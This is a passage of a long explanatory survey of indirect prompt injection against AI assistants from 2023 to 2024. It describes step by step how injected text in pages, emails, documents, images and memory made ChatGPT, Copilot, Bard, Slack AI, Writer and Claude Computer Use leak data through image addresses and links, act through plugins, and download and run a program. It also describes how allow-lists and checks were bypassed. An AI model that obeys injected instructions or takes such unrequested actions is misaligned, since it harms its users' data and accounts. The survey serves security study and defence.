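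Giving personal information to a chatbot is less obviously routine, but later research suggests that many people will do it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built 12 chatbots by combining three open models with four strategies, one of them benign. The malicious chatbots got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information, according to King's College London. Those chatbots were malicious from the start, however, while the data pirate attack took over an assistant that people already used. Users might have become suspicious when it suddenly asked personal questions, or they might have trusted it because it was Microsoft's.

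The reply is weakest for Imprompter. Willison (2024) explains that its prompt is disguised because users are more likely to paste a prompt they find on a prompt-sharing site if its purpose is not apparent. But gibberish from a stranger may also put people off, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether anyone would use it.

The objection is therefore reasonable as an argument about how many people would have fallen victim in 2023, but it is a much weaker defence of the products. A user who asks about the weather has not agreed to instructions in an open web page, and advice about good habits does not help someone who cannot see them.

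## 2023: data sent out through images and plugins

The data pirate attack needed a click to get the data out, and Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT needed the victim to paste in the attacker's text. During 2023, researchers avoided both steps by combining automatic image loading with poisoned web pages, documents and pictures. They got data out of chatbots made by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Writer, a smaller company.

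### How an image address carries data

Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which a few punctuation marks stand for bold text, a link or an image. To include an image, the model writes its web address and the chat window fetches the picture. An attack uses this in four steps:

1. The poisoned content instructs the model to add an image from the attacker's server to its answer and to put certain data at the end of the address.
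2. The model writes the address, adding for instance a summary of the conversation, encoded so that it fits in a web address.
3. The chat window turns the notation into an image, and the user's browser requests that address from the attacker's server.
4. The server records the address in its log, as web servers commonly do, and the attacker reads the data there.

The image request carries the data, so the image does not have to exist. An attacker can serve a single transparent pixel to avoid a broken image in the answer.

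When images load automatically, data can be sent out without any action by the user. In the 2023 demonstrations, however, the victim still had to open, request or upload the poisoned content first.

### Bing Chat, April to June 2023

*Bing Chat*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a web page that contained an instruction for the chatbot and, further down, a secret. When the user opened the page and began to chat, the injected instruction took control of Bing Chat immediately, but the chatbot added an image only after two more turns of conversation. The image's address contained the secret and a short encoded summary of the page and the conversation, all of which was sent to Rehberger's server.

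The victim had to open the page, start a conversation and continue it for two turns. Rehberger wrote the delay into the instruction to show that an attacker could control the chatbot over several turns, so a real attacker could have left it out.

Bing Chat could access only the open page and the conversation. The owner of a page usually knows what is on it, so the danger came mainly from text that other people had added. Rehberger concluded that a comment or an advertisement was enough to steal any other data on the same page. That data could include account details shown only to a logged-in customer.

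He reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft told him it was fixed. His earlier attacks no longer worked, at least partly because Microsoft had introduced a content security policy, a list of approved domains that a website sends with its pages. The browser then refuses to load material from any other domain. Microsoft's list allowed images from four Bing domains, which the chatbot needed for tasks such as showing pictures it had created.

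Bing Chat could still follow instructions on a poisoned page and write the attacker's image address, but the browser would not request the image. The policy blocks the request however persuasive the injected text is, while training has not made the model itself as reliable.

### ChatGPT plugins

Rehberger reported the same flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI on 9 April. According to *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI eventually replied that displaying images was a feature and it planned no changes. Plugins made the attack easier. These add-ons from other companies let ChatGPT read web pages or act in other services, much as connectors do now. With WebPilot, a plugin that fetches pages, the victim no longer had to paste anything. Asking ChatGPT to read the attacker's page was enough to leak the earlier conversation through an image.

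A web page could also make ChatGPT start a second plugin. In one of Rehberger's tests, text on a website made ChatGPT search for flights through the travel company Expedia. A journalist reproduced this for the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* by adding an instruction to a copy of one of the site's articles. ChatGPT summarised the copy correctly, then searched for flights from Seattle to Hawaii without asking, but did not book any.

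The journalist was less successful with Samoilenko's image attack. ChatGPT refused to insert an image into every answer on the grounds that this was unsafe. He also estimated that a chatbot might follow injected instructions only half the time or less. Such refusals were not a dependable defence, since Rehberger was still leaking conversations through images that December.

His next demonstration used Zapier, a service that can act in a user's mailbox and many other accounts. Willison, who linked to it on 19 May 2023, called it the first working attack he had seen that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, the victim had switched on Zapier and a browsing plugin, WebPilot, and had given Zapier access to the mailbox, which counts as configuration. The only user step was to have ChatGPT read the attacker's page. ChatGPT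 then fetched the latest email through Zapier, summarised it in 20 words, added the summary to a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address with WebPilot. Because WebPilot made the request, the attack didn't need an image.

Zapier quickly added a confirmation that the user had to give while logged in. A simple confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because the injected text could have told ChatGPT to follow it.

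Another plugin, Chat with Code, let ChatGPT work on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes a malicious page that made ChatGPT switch all of a user's private code repositories to public. The attack needed no separate step to send the data out, because anyone could now read the code. The victim had done no more than in the flight search, and the damage differed only because different plugins were switched on.

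OpenAI's policy was to reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation. Rehberger found that 51 of 445 approved plugins used OAuth, a standard way for users to let one service act for them in another. He tested a few of these and found more that a web page could misuse, so OpenAI was evidently not enforcing the policy consistently. He contacted the company about the problem at least four times, with little result. OpenAI did remove Chat with Code and later withdrew plugins altogether.

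Image addresses are an awkward way to send a large amount of text. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* describes how Rehberger got round this in September 2023 by combining them with plugins. In the injected text, he told ChatGPT to record the whole conversation with any suitable plugin the user had enabled. The plugin produced a document, a diagram or a video with the conversation in its subtitles, and returned a link to it. ChatGPT then leaked the link through an image address, which gave the attacker access to the whole conversation. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and received only an automated reply.

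### Bard: a way out through Google's own domain

By September 2023, Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, could read a user's email and documents. Rehberger worked with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake on an attack that used a shared Google document. Anyone can share a document with a stranger without asking, so the attacker could deliver it without the victim's help. But the victim then had to bring the document into a conversation with Bard.

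Bard's content security policy blocked images from Rehberger's server. But it allowed every address under google.com, and Google lets customers run small programs there through a service called Apps Script. Rehberger wrote a program that copied whatever it received into a document of his own. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, he took ten tries to get the instruction right, and Bard needed several examples before it put the data in the correct place.

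The attack took the first 20 words of the user's conversation. Bard could also read mail and files, but the demonstration did not steal any. Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September. After he asked about it, Google confirmed on 19 October that the flaw was fixed. The policy had not changed and images still appeared, so he inferred that Google now filtered out attempts to insert data into image addresses. The findings became public in early November.

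Rehberger described the image loading as "zero click", which is accurate for that stage, but the attack as a whole still depended on the victim using the shared document.

### Writer: "not a security issue"

Writer sold companies an assistant that drafted text from their own files and from web pages. Greshake and the security company PromptArmor attacked it through a web page that hid instructions in white text on a white background. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) describes a user who finds the page, adds it as a source, uploads a confidential file and asks Writer for a report. Writer reads the page, puts the contents of the file into an image address and displays the image.

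This attack required more work from the victim than asking Bard about a document, and it depended on the user choosing the poisoned page. But each step was an intended use of the product, and the loss was greater. The test file contained invented customer names, social security numbers, revenue figures and salaries, and PromptArmor obtained all of it. The attack could also reach chat history.

Writer had a content security policy too, but it allowed any address under cloudfront.net, a domain that Amazon uses to deliver content for its customers. PromptArmor received the data at an address under that domain.

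PromptArmor reported the flaw to Writer on 29 November 2023. On 5 December Writer replied that it did not consider this a security issue, because real customer accounts had no access to websites. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw, heard nothing more and published its findings on 15 December. By 19 December, Writer had stopped displaying images and clickable links. Blocking links was sensible because PromptArmor had also shown versions of the attack that needed one click.

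OpenAI and Writer both declined at first to treat the leak as a flaw. OpenAI's position was easier to defend while victims had to paste in the attacker's text themselves. Google used similar reasoning about Vertex AI, its service for developers, where users also had to paste in the text. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* reports that Google rated the flaw high in impact but low in likelihood, and Rehberger agreed. The argument that victims had to paste in the text no longer applied to ChatGPT once a plugin could fetch it from a web page.

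### Instructions inside pictures

In autumn 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could analyse pictures. An image could now carry the injection into the conversation as well as the data out of it. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, collected three demonstrations:

- Meet Patel uploaded a picture of a sentence telling the model to stop describing the picture and say hello, and it did.
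- Riley Goodside wrote in off-white letters on a white square. A person saw a blank image, but the model followed the text and mentioned a sale at a cosmetics shop.
- Rehberger used a cartoon robot whose speech bubbles contained instructions to leak the conversation. When he uploaded it in the middle of a private chat, ChatGPT put a summary of the chat into an image address and his server received it.

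The victim in Rehberger's attack had to upload the attacker's picture, and the rest was automatic. Only the conversation was at risk. The text in the picture's speech bubbles was easy to read, so a careful user might have noticed it. Goodside's test suggests that an attacker could have hidden the text, although Goodside didn't try to steal anything.

OpenAI knew that pictures could carry instructions. In safety documentation quoted by The Decoder, it explained that text filters cannot search for attacks inside an image, so the defence has to rely on the model's own vision. It also reported that the launch version was less likely to follow instructions in images. Willison was surprised that the data got out, though not that the model could be fooled. He had assumed that OpenAI would block images from outside servers. Rehberger had reported six months earlier that such images could leak data.

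### Why fixing each product did not end the technique

OpenAI's first fix came in December 2023, a day after Rehberger had used the flaw on a consenting victim in a live demonstration. The ChatGPT website began checking with an OpenAI server whether an image address was safe before loading it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how Rehberger tested the check with 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, which was enough to spell out "hi" one request at a time. This method was slow, conspicuous and useless for stealing a document, but it could still leak a very short secret.

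The check also ran only on the website. The iPhone app lacked it, and OpenAI released the macOS app without it in 2024. Each app has its own code for displaying answers, so developers have to add the check to each one.

The fix for Bing Chat did not protect chat products that other Microsoft teams built later. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products in which Rehberger had found and reported the image flaw. Five were Google's and three were Microsoft's, counting GitHub's coding assistant. Rehberger had no way to find every vulnerable product, and some vendors did not respond to reports. PromptArmor reported the flaw in HuggingChat, a chatbot from the AI company Hugging Face, on 1 December 2025 and had received no response when it published *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*.

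Vendors also chose different remedies. Anthropic's assistant Claude had leaked a conversation after a user uploaded a file with hidden instructions. Within two weeks of Rehberger's report in July 2023, Anthropic changed Claude to show images only if the user clicked a button. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* calls this fix imperfect, since a user may still click, but it ended the automatic leak.

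A content security policy is stronger when its list of allowed domains is short and the vendor controls everything on them. Bard and Writer did not meet the second condition. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published in January 2026, describes the same mistake in the mail service Superhuman, which had allowed docs.google.com, where anyone can create an online form. An attacker's email made the assistant write an image address that submitted the contents of other emails to such a form. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail, without opening the attacker's message. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features three days after the report.

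OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that lists of approved sites are unreliable because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI now checks the exact address instead. ChatGPT may load it automatically if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already found it on the public web. An address the model has just assembled from a user's private data will normally fail this test, and ChatGPT then looks for another source or warns the user.

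This is much better than the 2023 check, but the single-letter trick could still work. An attacker could publish a page for each letter, wait for the crawler to find them all, and have the model request them in the order that spells out the data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests stopping the model from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make longer messages harder to send.

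Image rules also cover only requests for images, and sometimes only those made by the browser. After Microsoft restricted image loading in Copilot in response to EchoLeak, researchers got other Microsoft services to make the request instead, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Superhuman's assistant could open web pages to answer questions, and PromptArmor made it send email contents in the address of a page. No image rule would have stopped that attack or the theft of email through Zapier in 2023.

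## 2024: assistants that search mail, messages and the web

In most 2023 attacks, the victim led the assistant to the poisoned content by opening a page, giving it a web address or uploading a file. By 2024, companies were selling assistants that searched a user's mail, messages and documents before answering, and that search could retrieve the attacker's text. The victim still had to ask the assistant something, but no longer had to choose the poisoned content or know that it existed.

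### How retrieval selects a text

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe the usual retrieval method in *ConfusedPilot*, and they believe Microsoft 365 Copilot also used it. The software cuts documents into blocks and uses an embedding model to turn each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, compares the question's list with those of the blocks, and adds the closest blocks to the context window.

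An attacker's text therefore competes with everything else in the mailbox. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that score each text for similarity to the user's question and pass the top five to the language model. Across 11 standard document collections, ordinary malicious text never reached the top five for natural questions. Many earlier experiments had avoided this problem, for example by putting the injection in the newest email and having the user ask about that email. But when Chang and colleagues tailored the text to the expected question, a single email was enough to steal data. In over 80% of trials, a system built on GPT-4o that was asked to summarize emails on a common topic sent out the user's SSH keys, files that give access to other computers.

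The user's question can be innocent, but the attacker has to anticipate its subject. The poisoned content stays in the mailbox or shared drive, and any later question on that subject can bring it into the context window. Brodt and colleagues call this "retrieval-dependent persistence".

RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested how a retrieved document can change Copilot's answer. In their invented company, a saleswoman called Eve shared a false sales report with her director, Bob. When Bob asked Copilot about jacket sales, it gave him both Eve's figures and the genuine ones, with links to both reports, so he had reason to be suspicious. To hide the genuine report, Eve added a sentence giving her document precedence over all others. Copilot then left out the genuine report, although Eve had no access to Bob's other files. Another instruction stopped Copilot from citing its source. Bob only had to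 ask a routine question, but the attacker had to be a colleague who could share files with him.

### Slack AI: a message in a channel the victim never joined

Slack is a messaging service for workplaces, and Slack AI answered questions about the messages in it. It searched the private channels of the person asking and every public channel in the company's workspace, including channels that person had never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on a developer who had saved an API key, a password that programs use to log in to a service, in a private channel with no other members:

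1. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel and posts a message there that names the service and contains an instruction for Slack AI.
2. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. Retrieval brings both the private message and the attacker's message into the context window.
3. Slack AI displays a false error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key, but the developer sees only the link text.
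4. The developer clicks, and the key arrives at the attacker's server.

The victim had to ask Slack AI a question and then click the link. The attacker never had access to the private channel and did not need to know what the key looked like, because Slack AI copied it into the link.

The developer had little chance of tracing the attack, because the answer cited only the private channel and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, the victim asked for a summary of a colleague's messages and got a link to a phishing page. Slack AI cited the attacker's channel in this case but not in the first, so users could not rely on its citations to reveal an attack.

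The attacker needed an account in the workspace, so only insiders, or outsiders who had taken over an insider's account, could carry out the attack. PromptArmor expected this limit to weaken after 14 August 2024, when Slack AI also began to search uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. An employee might then upload a PDF from outside without noticing the instructions hidden in it. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change, so it did not demonstrate this route.

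It reported the flaw to Slack on the same day. Slack asked for more information on 15 and 16 August, then replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. According to Slack, the information requested in the first video was in a public channel, which every member could search, and "This is intended behavior." The reply addressed who may read a public message, but not whether such a message should be able to control an answer containing private data. Slack may have genuinely misunderstood the attack, which Willison (2024), in a post of the same title, called "a little hard to follow".

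PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch that day. Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not explain in the statement what the patch changed.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot: one email that fetched others

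Johann Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot exploited its ability to search a user's mail and files. In the Slack attack, retrieval had delivered the attacker's message. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how the user pointed Copilot to the poisoned content, and Copilot's search then collected the data to be stolen.

The attacker sent an email or shared a document containing an injection. When the user asked Copilot about it, such as what its key points were, the injected text made Copilot search for another email, such as one containing login codes, without asking for approval. Copilot then displayed a link containing the body of that email, and clicking the link sent the text to the attacker.

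Rehberger concealed the data with ASCII smuggling. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a set of characters that mirror ordinary letters and digits but are invisible on screen. In the injected text, he told Copilot to rewrite the stolen email in these characters and append it to the link's address, and he included a short example to help the model convert it correctly. Because the added characters were invisible, the user saw a short, harmless-looking address.

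The click was necessary because Microsoft had restricted automatic image loading after Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bing Chat. Attackers could still steal data, but they again needed the user's help.

Anyone who could email the victim or share a document with them could try this, even without an account in the victim's organisation. Rehberger showed that the attack could steal sales figures and the one-time codes that Slack sends to confirm a login. He also noted that Copilot could retrieve the poisoned content without the user asking about it directly, and that the injection could stay inactive until a particular person used Copilot on it.

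Microsoft took some time to accept how serious the flaw was:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Rehberger reports the invisible characters |
| 18 January | Microsoft closes the report as low severity; Rehberger objects that it would be more serious as part of a longer attack |
| 10 February | He submits a complete attack that steals sales data |
| 13 February | Microsoft opens a case |
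| 14 March | He shares a version that steals login codes |
| 9 April | Microsoft asks for time until the end of May |
| 16 May | Microsoft is still working on a fix |
| 2 July | Rehberger reports that his attack no longer works |
| 24 August | He presents the attack at the HITCON security conference |

Microsoft fixed the flaw less than five months after the complete report. It did not answer when Rehberger asked how, but Copilot appeared to have stopped displaying links.

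### Zenity's demonstrations: questions an attacker can guess

Two weeks before Rehberger's talk, the security company Zenity showed attacks on the same assistant at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Michael Bargury, its chief technology officer, and his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat focused on malicious content that the victim had never opened. According to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*, Copilot searched mail by default, so the attacker's email only had to be in the mailbox when the victim asked a suitable question. Bargury's slide deck, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), adds that Copilot read Teams messages from other organisations and did not distinguish outside senders from colleagues.

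In one demonstration, the user asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details. The attacker, anticipating the question, had sent an email containing a different account number and instructions to ignore other sources. Copilot gave the user the attacker's number but cited a genuine file. Bargury told Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that the reference still pointed to valid information the victim had created. The citation would have reassured a user who only glanced at it, but opening the file and comparing the numbers would have exposed the fraud.

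This attack had no exfiltration stage and needed no link. The money would move only if the victim made the payment, which they presumably already intended to do when they asked for the bank details.

In another demonstration, the user asked how to reach an administration page for Microsoft's business software. According to the slides, Copilot did not normally put web addresses in its answers, so the injected text made it search the web for the attacker's site and attach the result as a reference. This made the answer look sourced. To steal a password, the attack still needed the user to open the site and type the password in, on what TechTarget describes as a fake Microsoft login page.

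A third attack got Copilot to find sensitive data, analyse it and send it out through Bing search results, according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*. Willison, in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, notes that a request to summarise an email triggered it. Zenity Labs lists three further demonstrations of what an intruder could do with Copilot, but these required an account that the attacker had already taken over, so they don't show how much help an outsider would need to get in. One used a tool called LOLCopilot to write phishing messages in the account owner's style and address them to frequent contacts.

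Bargury compared the attacks from outside to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs his own programs on someone else's machine. The comparison describes the attacker's control over Copilot's answers and searches better than it describes how he gains that control, since, according to Bargury's own slides, the user must ask a question the attacker can guess. This requirement is a modest obstacle when the question is a common one, such as a request to summarize mail, but a bigger one when the attacker has to know which supplier a company is about to pay.

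Bargury counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, some of which scanned its inputs and outputs, but he told Schwartz that a single carefully written message could still get past them. He said Zenity was working with Microsoft on everything in the talk. Zenity Labs reported that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, later added the bank-details attack as a case study.

### Gemini for Workspace: a summary without a question

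In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024) of the security company HiddenLayer tried injections against Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, Slides and Drive. Google had put the assistant in a sidebar in these products, and it had reached millions of users by the time of the tests, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Shows How Threat Actors Could Abuse Google’s Gemini AI Assistant*.

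| Product | Where the instruction was | What the user had to do | What Gemini displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | An email with a harmless subject line | Ask what was in the email | A silly greeting and a poem instead of the contents |
| Gmail | White text in an email | Ask about a trip to Cancún | A false warning about a stolen password, with an address imitating Google's |
| Slides | The speaker notes | Open the presentation and the sidebar | A poem whose lines began with the words of a 1980s song title |
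| Drive | A document named after Chopin | Ask for a summary of another document, about bananas | The attacker's output instead of the summary |

The Slides test needed the least from the victim. Gemini summarised presentations automatically to save users from typing a request, so the victim only had to open the presentation. This makes it a one-click attack.

In the Drive test, Gemini retrieved a poisoned document that had nothing to do with the question, but Martin and Yeung had placed only two documents in the account, so the attacker's text had almost no competition. When they shared the poisoned Chopin document with a different account and asked about bananas there, Gemini replied that it had found no such document, though it suggested summarising the poisoned one. The injection worked across accounts after they gave the shared document a title that mentioned bananas. These results agree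 with the later finding by Chang and colleagues that relevance is a real barrier, and suggest that a well-chosen title can sometimes overcome it.

None of these tests took data from the user. Even the false password warning would have done harm only if the victim had visited the address and entered a password. Google closed the Gmail report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and gave a similar answer about Slides. A false security warning in Google's own sidebar hardly seems like intended behavior, since users have more reason to trust it there than in a stranger's email.

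The weakness was still present in 2025. In a demonstration that year, described in iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a user clicked a button to summarise an email and Gemini displayed a false alert with a telephone number to call. Google now tells users on a help page that Gemini may warn them about a malicious email or leave it out of a summary. In April 2026, Gavish wrote for Google's AI security team, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that indirect prompt injection was not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

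### ChatGPT Search: a page the testers supplied

In December 2024 the Guardian tested whether hidden text could change the product advice given by ChatGPT's new web search, then available to paying customers. Its journalists built a fake page about a camera, gave it to ChatGPT and asked whether the camera was worth buying. ChatGPT listed advantages and disadvantages when the page had no hidden text, Notebookcheck reports. When hidden text instructed it to be favourable, its answer was entirely positive every time, even if the visible reviews were negative, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*.

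The journalists also tried hidden praise without any instruction, and this made the answer more positive. It was not strictly prompt injection, because ChatGPT was summarising reviews, some of which were fake and invisible to the reader. A defence that recognises instructions would not catch them. Eve's false sales report had been less effective without an instruction because Copilot displayed the genuine report next to it. In the Guardian's test, by contrast, the page was the only source the journalists had asked ChatGPT to use.

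The test provides little evidence about retrieval because the tester supplied the page, much as victims in 2023 had asked a plugin to read one. Someone who asked ChatGPT to recommend a camera would be at risk only if its search found the attacker's page. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher whom the Guardian consulted, nevertheless saw a high risk that people would build websites specifically to manipulate chatbots, according to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. He also thought OpenAI could solve part of the problem.

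Search Engine Journal suggested that Bing, on which ChatGPT's search partly relied, would probably exclude pages with hidden text. The security company Tenable (2025) described a way round that protection. Its website detected ChatGPT's search system and served it the injection, but served a harmless, indexable page to every other visitor, including Bing.

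## 2024: memory, computer-using agents and self-copying prompts

Most attacks before mid-2024 affected one answer or one conversation, and an attacker who wanted more had to get the victim to repeat the steps. Three developments that year let a single step by the victim do far more damage. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that lasted between conversations, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and researchers wrote injections that copied themselves from one assistant to another.

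### SpAIware: an instruction that ChatGPT remembered

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users at the start of September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The model can use a memory tool to save notes, such as the user's name, and it receives them again in later conversations. If a note contains an attacker's instruction, the model receives that too, even if the user never returns to the page it came from. Greshake and colleagues had shown the same effect in 2023, but only in a mock application.

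In May 2024 Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that an injection could plant false memories in ChatGPT. At first, the attack did not work through web browsing. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes a test in which ChatGPT fetched his web page but did not use the memory tool, and he suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a mitigation to browsing. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

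A month later he sent OpenAI a demonstration that was harder to classify that way, because the planted memory stole data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* sets out the attack:

1. The user has ChatGPT analyse an untrusted document or visit an untrusted website.
2. The injected text makes ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory.
3. In later conversations, ChatGPT follows that instruction and leaks the user's messages and its own replies through the addresses of invisible images.

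Only the first of these is a user step, and it is an ordinary one. The attacker gains nothing unless the victim keeps using ChatGPT, but the later conversations can be unrelated to the poisoned content. For example, someone could open a poisoned page on Monday and have the details of a medical question stolen on Friday.

The demonstration used ChatGPT's macOS app, which, like the Android app, still lacked the website's address check. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 1.2024.247 in September, about three months after the full report. Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on 20 September. He later said the fix also covered the iPhone app.

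OpenAI had only stopped the app from sending data out through images, the last step of the attack. A website or document could still make ChatGPT store a memory after one careless moment by the user. Rehberger advised users to check their stored memories regularly and delete any they did not recognise, or to use temporary chats, which have no memory.

### Orders fetched from GitHub

Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes a follow-up to SpAIware that Rehberger reported to OpenAI in early October 2024. SpAIware's stored instruction never changed, so ChatGPT did the same thing in every conversation. The new version's instruction told ChatGPT to visit a web page and carry out whatever orders it found there, so the attacker could change the orders at any time without further help from the victim.

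The victim again took one step, which was to have ChatGPT open a post on GitHub. Rehberger had planned for ChatGPT to check for instructions once a day, but in the demonstration he had it check whenever a new conversation began or the user typed a greeting. ChatGPT normally reused saved copies of pages it had read, so the stored instruction also included a counter that pointed ChatGPT to a new post each time.

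The instructions in the demonstration were harmless. They changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory to Neo and his age to 102, then had ChatGPT draw a picture based on these false memories. Rehberger also extracted data from ChatGPT again. OpenAI's check approved addresses on a Microsoft cloud storage service where any customer can rent space and read its access logs, so he opened an account and had ChatGPT send the data there. Google and Writer had made the same mistake in 2023.

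Rehberger described this as the basis for a new kind of botnet, a network of compromised machines that obey one operator. He showed that a compromised ChatGPT account could receive orders and send back data, but he did not build a network of victims. Ordinary malware can fetch orders without the user's involvement, but in the demonstration ChatGPT fetched them only when the user started talking to it.

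He recommended that OpenAI ask users for confirmation before saving a memory and stop ChatGPT from using tools automatically once a conversation contains untrusted material. With the first measure, an attack would need the user's approval before one careless visit could cause a lasting problem. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* and Radware's *ZombieAgent* describe later attacks that also planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

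### An agent that ran a stranger's program

Anthropic released Claude Computer Use as a public beta in October 2024. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) describes how it worked. The user typed a request in a chat window, and Claude viewed the screen through screenshots, operated the mouse and keyboard, and ran system commands. It could do research, find files or solve problems with the computer.

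Rehberger tested it within days of its release. The attack required only that Claude open a web page he had prepared, though Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* does not quote the request he gave Claude. Text on the page instructed Claude to download and run a program. Claude rejected his first versions, which used system commands for the download, and objected that the address was untrusted. It then followed a short request in everyday language. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work".

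Claude followed the link and downloaded the file. When it could not find the file in the expected folder, it searched the computer, changed the file's permissions so that it could run, and started it. The page had not explained how to do any of this, so Claude filled the gaps in the attacker's instructions with the same problem-solving ability that made it useful.

The program connected the computer to a server that Rehberger controlled, which let him run commands on the computer himself. Brodt and colleagues treat this as a case where prompt injection only starts the attack and conventional malware takes over. After that, the attacker no longer needs the model, so ending the conversation or improving Claude's training would not remove the program.

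The attacks on Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot had given attackers only the assistant's permissions. This one let Rehberger run his own code on the machine, as phone spyware does, after a single request from the user. The attack had little reach in October 2024 because probably few people were running an experimental agent, and they still had to send it to the attacker's page. A user who gives an agent a longer task, such as comparing suppliers, may not choose any of the pages it visits.

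Anthropic had warned of the risk. TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable to worrying command prompt* quotes its suggestion to take precautions to "isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions". The company also cautioned that the feature might not always behave as intended. Isolation would not have stopped Claude from running the program, but the attacker would have gained control of a machine with little worth stealing. Rehberger acknowledged that Anthropic was open about the danger, and regarded the problem as a basic design flaw of such agents in general.

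### Morris II: how a prompt copies itself

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another, often without help from users. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (March 2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described a worm made of text. They named it Morris II after the Morris worm, which a Cornell student released on the early internet in 1988.

The worm depends on what they call an adversarial self-replicating prompt. If *G* is the model, *x* the attacker's text, *w* and *y* the text around it, and ‖ means that one text follows another, the prompt works when

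*G*(*w* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*) → payload ‖ *x*

The model's output contains both the result of a malicious task and a complete copy of the attacker's text. The injection can therefore take effect again if another model reads that output, whereas an ordinary injection stops working once the first model has answered.

To spread, the copy needs a route to another assistant. Cohen and colleagues built an email assistant that provided one. It stored all sent and received mail in a database, used retrieval to find earlier messages relevant to each new email, and wrote and sent replies automatically. The worm then spread as follows:

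1. The attacker emails the first victim. The assistant replies and stores the message, including the self-copying prompt.
2. A third person, who has nothing to do with the attack, writes to the victim about something else.
3. Retrieval adds the stored message to the context window along with other old emails. The model writes a reply that contains addresses and phone numbers from those emails and a copy of the prompt.
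4. The assistant sends the reply. The third person's assistant stores it and is now infected too.

They tested the worm on 50 real emails from one researcher's account, using GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They took the 25 received emails in turn as the new message and varied the number of old emails that retrieval supplied. For Gemini Pro they report these ranges:

| Old emails supplied to the model | Chance that retrieval included the worm | Success in copying itself and leaking data | Spread to a new assistant |
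|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 emails |

A longer context was more likely to include the worm, but the model was less likely to copy it exactly, so the worm spread fastest at medium lengths. With 5 to 10 old emails, GPT-4 gave the same results as Gemini Pro. For 35 to 50 old emails, the paper gives two incompatible success rates, 30–50% and 0–30%. The sample was also only 25 incoming emails, so a retrieval rate of 5–10% means that the system retrieved the worm for only one or two of them.

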